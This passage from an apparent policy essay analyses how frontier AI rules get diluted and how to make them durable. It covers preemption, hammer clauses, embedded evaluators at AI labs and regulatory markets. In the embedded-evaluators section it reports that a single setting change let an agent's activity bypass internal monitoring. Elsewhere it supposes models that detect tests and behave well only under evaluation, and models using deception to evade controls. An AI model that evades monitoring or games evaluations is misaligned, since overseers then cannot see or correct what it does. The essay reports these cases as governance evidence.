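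There is some evidence of both. In the study of 90 air-pollution rules, most changes weakened the rules, and these rules were routine proposals from an agency carrying out a statute. California and New York both dropped outside audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main bills in California, New York and Michigan had all shifted their focus from liability toward transparency.

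The pattern is less consistent for definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June 2026 federal draft with the California and New York laws. The draft was narrower in that it left out developers with revenue of $50 million or less and did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical incident. It was broader in that it counted catastrophes that build up over several incidents and required reports of critical incidents that had not yet harmed anyone. Pressure to weaken a bill may fall mostly on its duties and penalties rather than its definitions.

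Bargaining probably removes protective clauses first. A company has little reason to fight a duty to publish a document it already has, and a strong reason to fight a clause that could stop a release. If a company most resists the clauses that would change its conduct, each concession removes more protection than its length in the bill suggests. But the Volcker rule's paperwork was expensive for small banks without protecting anyone, and a duty to report incidents can be valuable even if it costs companies little, because a report may reveal a danger that nobody had considered. The clauses that companies resist most are therefore only sometimes the protective ones, and each has to be checked.

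The claim that repair will come too late is the hardest to judge. The abilities of frontier models have been doubling in months, while the EU AI Act took more than three years to pass. But legislators can move faster when they are alarmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act was introduced only seven weeks after the June draft. Introducing a bill is easier than passing one, though, and by early December Congress had still not passed it. The claim is also much weaker for rules on uses such as hiring software, where a late repair still prevents most of the future harm.

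The advice to plan for dilution still holds despite these doubts, because it doesn't depend on all four premises being true. A sponsor who sees even a moderate chance of losing the most important clause should decide in advance which clauses to defend and which to trade away. That doesn't mean the sponsor should ask for more than the public needs. Opponents who suspect padding will demand larger cuts, and if the padded bill passes unchanged, the public gets a rule that even its authors consider too strict.

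### When weakening is correction

A weaker rule can be better. Chinese regulators, for example, dropped a requirement that developers guarantee truthful output, which no developer could have done. Officials may also learn what a rule would cost only after they propose it and hear from the people who would have to pay.

Early drafts can also target the wrong risks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and its draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The change strengthened the law in this case, but it shows how little drafters may know about what they will need to regulate. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, whose statement on the FRONTIER Act appears in Capitol Releases, argued that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work".

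Corrections can still leave a rule too weak if officials hear mostly about one kind of mistake. Suppose a draft has ten clauses that are too strict and ten that are too lenient. Companies find nine of the strict ones, because they would have to comply with them. Public-interest groups have fewer staff and find three of the lenient ones. Officials fix all twelve. Each change is an improvement when examined on its own, but the final rule has one clause that is too strict and seven that are too lenient.

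For a single change, four questions help to separate correction from dilution:

1. Did anyone produce new evidence for the change?
2. Does the rule still serve its stated aim?
3. Who gained?
4. Could people who disagreed challenge the change before it became final?

Whether weakening a rule is a loss depends mostly on how the change affects the rule's aim. A company can benefit when a pointless requirement is removed, so its benefit is mainly a reason to check the evidence more carefully. An open process matters because outsiders may know something that neither the officials nor the company mentioned.

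The removal of yearly audits from California's SB 53 does badly on this test. No new evidence against audits seems to have prompted it, and the academics who advised Governor Newsom had spoken well of independent assessment only three months earlier. One aim of the law is to hold large developers to the safety frameworks they publish. Without auditors, the state has to learn of a breach from the developer, a whistleblower or an accident. The developers gained by avoiding the cost of an audit and the risk of an unfavourable report. Supporters of audits had only a few weeks to object before the final vote, and insisting might have caused the whole bill to fail.

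A defender of the change could reply that frontier model auditing is immature, and that compulsory audits might have produced worthless certificates. But the audits would not have begun until 2030, so legislators could have kept the clause and reviewed it in 2029, when they would know much more about whether auditors were ready. Dilution is therefore the better description, unless the legislators had a good reason that they did not make public.

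### Do weak laws lead to strong ones?

Supporters of weak laws see them as preparation. A law that only requires incident reports still gives an agency staff who learn how AI developers work. One report might describe a model that escaped its developer's control, which would give legislators a reason to act. When they write a stronger law, they can reuse existing definitions and reporting channels. The June federal draft, for example, used many of the same concepts as the California and New York laws.

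Climate researchers call this kind of strategy "policy sequencing". In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues developed a model of it, using Germany and California as examples. A new climate policy threatens powerful companies and has few organised supporters, so Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) recommends starting with steps that create supporters. A government might begin by subsidising solar panels. The companies that make and install the panels then grow and start to lobby for more climate policy. Panels also become cheaper, so a later carbon tax hurts households less and is easier to pass.

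Few AI laws work this way. A duty to publish a safety framework creates work for some of a developer's staff, but no outside business depends on it. Compulsory audits would create firms with a financial interest in keeping audits compulsory. By this reasoning, California gave up a future lobby for oversight as well as a check on developers. But auditors might also lobby for lucrative, undemanding audits, against the public's interest.

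Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, looked for such sequences in the G20 economies and 18 other countries. They sorted climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and carbon prices, and recorded when each country first used each type in six parts of its economy. Countries that adopted a national carbon price had first used all or nearly all the other types. The move from other policies to a carbon price took 5 to 18 years on average. Countries that already had a wider range of policies tended to set a higher price.

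This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove that the early policies caused the later ones. Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a government that already intends to tax carbon may pass subsidies first to prepare for it. The sequence is also based only on countries that eventually adopted a carbon price, so it leaves out any that passed a few weak policies and stopped. About 150 countries had no carbon price at the end of 2020. The study partly addresses this by comparing countries that adopted a price in a given year with countries that had not, and the adopters had more policies in place. Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas, in *Which drives what?*, note that only a few studies have measured the links between climate targets, strict policies and falling emissions. Even if sequencing works, 5 to 18 years is a discouraging timescale for frontier AI.

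Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals with the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which someone makes a small request and then a larger one. In one experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis, pooled the results of many studies and found only a small effect even under the best conditions. The correlation was 0.17, which corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation in how people responded.

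A later meta-analysis found more mixed effects. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 217 results on what people do after a good deed, from studies with more than 31,000 participants. A first good deed reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests to help others. In studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, people behaved somewhat worse after a good deed, as if they had earned the right to. Neither result is strong evidence about legislatures, where members change between one law and the next, votes are part of larger bargains, and companies lobby throughout.

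### How a weak law can get in the way

A small measure might also satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded a larger one. Raimi (2022) discusses this worry, known as "crowding out", in climate policy. In one survey experiment, 70 per cent of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer. Support fell to 55 per cent among participants who could also choose a much weaker measure, enrolling households in green electricity plans by default. In a later experiment, 60 per cent of participants supported the tax after considering the green default, compared with 72 per cent of those who had also read how little the default would achieve.

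Sponsors of a weak AI law could therefore limit crowding out by being frank about how little it does. That would be hard for a politician who has just spent a year getting it passed. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, for example, praised even the weakened version as the country's strongest.

Voluntary promises can have the same effect as weak laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The Joint Commitment that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is a programme of this kind, but the experiments concerned the environment and measured survey responses, not whether laws passed.

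So far there is little sign that weak AI laws crowd out stronger ones. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by December members of Congress were proposing much stronger laws. But serious incidents that summer could have hidden the effect, so this is only weak evidence against it.

A weak law can also give false assurance. A hospital might skip its own tests of a model because the developer complies with state law, unaware that the law lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

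Preemption is the most serious danger, because it can stop stronger rules directly. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

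Steinhauser's condition may be too easy to meet if it counts only laws that already exist. Suppose the strongest state law scores 0.2 on the yardstick for effective strength, and there is an even chance that some state will soon pass one that scores 0.6. Developers that release a model nationwide would have to follow the strictest law, so the expected score without federal action is 0.4. A federal law that scores 0.3 and blocks new state laws improves on today's 0.2 but is a loss compared with the expected 0.4. The same law without the preemption clause would be a clear gain. Trahan's December revision, which would leave stronger state laws in place, largely removes this objection.

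### Asking for what is needed or for what seems feasible

People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about how much to demand. In 2023 Connor Leahy, who led the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its real views. They had met many people who privately thought that work on artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, should stop. In public, these people supported milder measures, such as companies' scaling policies, because they were afraid of losing influence. Leahy and Gabe called this lying. They also thought it was a terrible strategy, because when so few people openly called for a halt, companies could dismiss the idea as extreme and tell politicians that even safety experts accepted further development.

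One reader answered that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if that is more likely to pass. Another, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that any social movement had succeeded without compromise. A third suspected that many people had not called for a halt because they didn't believe in one. The charge of lying does seem too broad, since a person can support a second-best policy without pretending it is the best. But Leahy and Gabe are right about those who do pretend, because legislators can't consider a concern that people keep private.

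Radical demands might help moderates too, by making them look reasonable, which social movement researchers call the "radical flank effect". A related tactic called "door-in-the-face", asking for too much and then settling for less, has little effect on individuals. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* found a correlation of 0.14 between using the tactic and people agreeing to the second request, and 0.08 between using it and people carrying the request out. The tactic also seems to work only if the second request follows quickly, so a sponsor who returns with a smaller bill a year later can't expect much from it.

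Much of the disagreement depends on how useful people think a weak law would be. Suppose an advocate can spend the next year on either a licensing law with a 10 per cent chance of passing or a reporting law with a 60 per cent chance. If the reporting law would give 30 per cent as much protection as the licensing law, it is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.18 against 0.10. If only a power to stop dangerous models would help much, and the reporting law would give 5 per cent as much protection, the licensing law is better, by 0.10 to 0.03. The two are equal at about 17 per cent. People who agree on each law's chance of passing can therefore choose opposite strategies because they disagree about how much protection a reporting law would give.

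The odds of passing a law can also change quickly. Licensing was a respectable idea in 2023, had little support in Washington in 2025, and was back in a Senate bill by December 2026. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported in September that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. An advocate who dismissed licensing as infeasible in 2025, though right at the time, would have been unprepared for its return a year later.

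People who want strong measures disagree about which ones. Some would pause AI development as soon as possible. Others think a short pause would achieve little, because developers would keep buying chips and improving their methods, and then resume with much larger training runs. This second group would rather build the government's ability to monitor developers and stop them when necessary. A reporting law helps the government monitor developers but doesn't help it stop them.

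In practice, the ambitious and the feasible strategies compete mainly for staff and money. Endorsing a modest bill takes little of either, so an organisation can do that and still spend most of its time arguing for a strict one. But if the modest bill would block stricter state laws, the endorsement itself could do harm.

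## Ways to make a policy harder to weaken

Companies often gain when an agency misses a deadline, because the old rules stay in force until it finishes. In 1984 the US Congress reversed this for hazardous waste. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency had resigned a year earlier amid a scandal over toxic waste clean-ups, and Congress no longer trusted the agency to act. It gave the agency a series of deadlines for deciding how firms must treat each group of wastes before burying them. If the agency had not set a treatment standard for a waste by May 1990, nobody could bury it.

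Lawyers call this a hammer clause. Chemical companies faced a complete ban if the agency missed its deadline, so firms that would normally have welcomed a delay had a reason to prevent one. The agency issued standards for the first group, solvents and dioxins, just before their ban would have begun in 1986, and it completed the last group just in time in 1990. A 1985 study by two environmental research institutes had found that the agency met only about 14 per cent of the deadlines Congress set. Working quickly may have made some of the standards worse. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected several of the last ones, partly because they let firms dilute certain wastes without removing the toxic chemicals.

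A legislative hammer, a consequence that takes effect automatically if a deadline is missed, has to be unpleasant enough to force action but bearable if it takes effect. In 2011 Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked, to make a committee agree on a budget. The committee failed, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress softened them that December. A legislature can always remove its own hammer, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which would have applied to companies whether or not the standards were ready. A better hammer would have brought the European Commission's own specifications into force if the standards committee was late, because companies that preferred to help write the details would then have wanted the committee to hurry.

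### Precise duties and thresholds that move

Congress can also leave an agency less to decide by writing numerical targets and deadlines into the law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of two pollutants by 90 per cent by 1975. Carmakers won several postponements, but each needed a public decision about a known target, whereas a duty to make "appropriate" cuts could have been weakened without anyone noticing. New cars met the original targets in the early 1980s.

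Legislators can specify who tests a frontier AI model, how long the testers get and what they may see, while letting the agency design the test.

Automatic updates to a policy's thresholds counter policy drift. In 1998 voters in Washington State tied the minimum wage to inflation, and since 2001 it has risen with prices without needing further votes. Congress, which has to vote on every increase, left the federal minimum at $7.25 for well over a decade after 2009.

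A threshold for AI is harder to index because the two reasonable ways to do it move the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. To keep covering that ability, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, which would bring in smaller developers each year. If legislators instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far, it would rise each year and cover only the leaders, but a model that seemed dangerous last year could fall below it without becoming any safer.

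*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more elaborate formula, modelled on bank capital rules. It multiplies a model's training computation by scores for its autonomy and reach, and a higher result triggers more testing, tighter isolation and more audits. Testing hours count for more when the testers have better access to the model. With illustrative weights of 0.2 for outside access and 1.0 for full access, 1,000 hours of outside testing count as 200, while 300 hours with access to the model's internals count as 300.

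The proposal is untested, and Mehta describes its weights as placeholders. Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the most advanced systems in the industry, so an unchanged model would score lower as others improved. Companies that could no longer lobby over the threshold would probably argue instead over the inputs, which they know the most about.

### People outside the agency

Illinois passed a law on face scans and other biometric data in 2008, and Texas passed a similar one in 2009. Illinois lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Facebook agreed to pay Illinois users $650 million. Texas did not bring its first case until 2022, though its $1.4 billion settlement with Meta, Facebook's owner, was larger.

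A right to sue is a remedy for weak enforcement, but it can produce disproportionate penalties. In a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, whose staff had scanned their fingers to use its computers, the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that each scan was a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Legislators limited damages the next year.

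Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under California's SB 53. Letting individuals sue would help less with frontier models than with face scans, because US federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show concrete harm, and few people could show that a skipped safety test had harmed them.

Public records of meetings make quiet lobbying easier to detect. Krawiec could count contacts over the Volcker rule only because the agencies published them. A log is easy to keep, but readers learn little from names and dates without the documents companies handed over. Open-meeting rules can also move discussion out of meetings. After a 1976 law required US commissions to hold their meetings in public, many commissioners began to settle matters through their staff and in written votes.

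Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger role for outsiders in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public-interest group three rights:

1. It sees everything the regulator sees.
2. It has a seat when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

A firm would then have to win over both the agency and the group. If it had a 30 per cent chance of winning over each, and the two were independent, it would have only a 9 per cent chance of winning over both. The group might also become too friendly with the firm, so Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for its place.

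Some evidence comes from workplace safety, where the economist David Weil found in 1991 that US inspectors visited unionised workplaces more often and examined them more thoroughly. Unions can request inspections and accompany inspectors, which resembles part of the proposal, but unionised workplaces may differ in other ways that explain the result. Groups also need money to use their rights. California's utilities commission orders companies to reimburse groups that contribute substantially to its decisions, and customers ultimately pay. An AI version would need technical staff with security clearance, and a group that opposed every release could block useful products.

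### Budgets, pay and later jobs

An agency that depends on a yearly budget can lose its staff without any change in the law. US bank regulators partly avoid this by charging fees and setting their own pay scales. Fees are riskier when firms can choose their regulator, as savings banks could before the financial crisis.

Independent funding protects an agency from the legislature better than from its own leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In early 2025 the bureau's acting director requested no money for the next quarter, and Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. Independence also gives voters fewer ways to restrain an agency that goes wrong.

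Higher pay gives officials more reason to serve honestly, and limits on their later employment make a firm's promise of a future job less valuable. The evidence that later jobs corrupt officials is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later defended companies had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to display their skill.

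Some US restrictions on what officials can do after leaving government apply only above a certain salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that federal salaries bunch just below that threshold, which suggests that some officials gave up pay to avoid the restrictions. A strict ban might remove that incentive, but it could also deter the few people who understand frontier models from joining the government.

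### Evaluators inside AI companies

In March 2026 METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Outside tests of a finished model would not have examined it.

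Embedded evaluators counter information capture because they can look for facts the company has not chosen to report. Unlike the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA, they do not work for the company they evaluate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR sent six people, who received company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

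A review that METR had begun before the announcement shows how much this access can reveal. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

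Readers could not check most of the reasoning in the review. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. In a companion study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the evidence itself should be public, because the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. Full publication isn't realistic, since some details could help attackers or competitors, but permission to redact anything non-public covers far more than those details.

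On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms vary between the organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, they can say so.

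Transluce has a six-week pilot with OpenAI, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these may be OpenAI's most capable ones. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but considers the terms a retreat from chief executive Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. The article also describes Goodfire's role as closer to contract work, because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

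The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR took no fee; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Taxpayers |
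| Who can redact | Anthropic | OpenAI, on request | Officials, who must protect trade secrets |
| Who can publish | METR | Transluce, except on internal-only models | The government |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | OpenAI | Congress |

The last row is the best argument for the draft, since a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation when a finding would hurt it most. But government evaluators might tell the public less. US bank examiners' reports are confidential, and officials worried about growth may want to keep a bad result quiet. Most of the draft's measures would also not start for 18 months. If METR's faster estimate of progress held, the tasks AI models can complete would become about 18 times as long in that time.

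How auditors are paid affects how accurately they report. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and spot-checked for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois's frontier AI law requires a yearly independent audit, but each developer hires its own auditor. METR and Transluce avoid this conflict of interest by not charging for their work, but this makes them dependent on donors and limits how many people they can send.

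### Does closeness breed capture?

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found examiners who deferred to the banks where they worked. One interviewee had seen capture set in within three weeks. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a group of trades, although roughly 65 examiners from another agency worked on its premises.

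Neither case includes a comparison with more distant supervision. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela made that comparison by studying what happened when a US bank regulator closed local offices. The banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and became more likely to fail, while similar nearby banks under other regulators did not. Having a local office is not the same as placing supervisors inside a bank, but the result suggests that the information lost by supervising from farther away matters more than the independence gained.

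Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes unequivocally that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Kwak's account of bank supervisors would predict that people with such ties are unduly sympathetic to the companies. METR's unwelcome finding about the early warning threshold is evidence against complete deference, but a single finding cannot show what its staff might have let pass. If the capture is weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, the evaluators are still worth having.

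Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, imposing a waiting period before they can join a developer, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Senior US bank examiners already face a one-year ban on working for banks they supervised. Rotation is hard to sustain when it takes months to learn a company's systems and few people are qualified. Outside review seems the best trade-off, because the evaluator who knows the company can stay while someone with no personal ties to the company checks the report.

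### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) goes further and proposes a market for regulators. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private firms that showed they could achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, whereas Ball's scheme lets developers decide whether to join.

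Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, while industry self-regulation lets companies make choices that belong to voters. Under their plan, elected governments would set the goals, and private regulators would compete to meet them better and more cheaply. A private regulator could operate in many countries under separate licences. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI at the time. These ties do not make the plan wrong, but they are a reason to examine it carefully.

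As with Ball's private bodies, companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The government could revoke a lax regulator's licence, but only if it noticed that the regulator was lax.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) modelled how governments might reward private regulators for doing good work. A careful regulator spends 1 unit on better tests, while a careless one spends nothing and catches nobody. If both receive the same flat payment, the careless regulator keeps more of it. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails. Companies behave safely when they see that a regulator is careful, so that regulator earns no bounties and loses the 1 unit it spent.

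The model's solution is to pay every regulator an amount g unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour. Suppose a careful regulator deters all such behaviour, while the government discovers a careless regulator's failure with probability q. The careful one earns g − 1 and the careless one expects (1 − q)g, so care pays only if:

q × g > 1

Any payment above 1 is enough if the government discovers every failure, but the payment has to exceed 4 if it discovers a quarter of them. A regulatory market therefore still needs a public agency with good inspectors. The model also assigns companies to regulators, so it does not test what would happen if companies could choose a lenient one. Assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, would prevent that choice but remove much of the competition that was supposed to improve the tests.

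### Firm rules and wrong rules

Nearly everything that makes a rule hard to weaken also makes it hard to correct. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose, which left officials no discretion for companies to exploit. In 1977, after studies linked the sweetener saccharin to bladder cancer in rats, the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban. Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats did not apply to people, and Congress removed the label requirement in 2000.

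The invented rule that no company may release a frontier model before an outside test shows how the trade-off works. It scored 0.21 on the yardstick for effective strength. Suppose its sponsors add three safeguards. The statute guarantees the testers 30 working days and bars developers from choosing them, which raises the share of the requirement kept from 0.7 to 0.9. A funded public-interest group can sue over untested releases, which raises the chance of enforcement from 0.5 to 0.7. If the agency has not published a test by the start date, every new model must wait 90 days before release, so the rule begins on time. The score becomes:

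0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.50

Suppose that in the second year of a testing requirement, testers discover that models can detect the test and behave well only while taking it. If the statute specifies the test, companies must keep running it until Congress acts, even though it is worthless, and customers may trust the results. An agency free to change the test can replace it within weeks, but a later administration can replace a good test with an easy one just as quickly.

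Making every change difficult is a crude solution. Suppose companies request ten changes, of which six would correct mistakes, each bringing the public 1 unit of benefit, and four would dilute the rule, each doing 2 units of harm.

| Procedure | Corrections accepted | Dilutions accepted | Net value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 80% | −1.6 |
| Difficult | 20% | 20% | −0.4 |
| Tests the evidence | 70% | 30% | +1.8 |

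The difficult procedure does less harm than the easy one only because it approves fewer changes of every kind, including corrections. If nine of the ten requests were corrections, the easy procedure would gain 5.6 units and the difficult one only 1.4. A procedure that tests the evidence would gain 5.7 units in that case and also does best in the original one, but it needs skilled staff and an opponent who can challenge the company's account.

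The sponsors could therefore fix the duty, the testing time and the choice of testers in the statute, but let the agency replace the test. The agency would have to publish its evidence, and the public-interest group would have 60 days to challenge any change that made the test easier. A stricter test could take effect immediately, much as the Montreal Protocol lets governments tighten existing controls without a new treaty. Making the test easier to tighten than to relax suits a danger that is growing quickly. It would be a mistake if the danger turned out to be small, because the rules could keep getting stricter, as US nuclear rules did for decades.

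A compulsory review every two years would limit that risk, but the default if the review ends in deadlock also matters. Opponents need to win at only one decision point if the rule expires unless legislators renew it, but at every decision point if it stays in force until legislators replace it.
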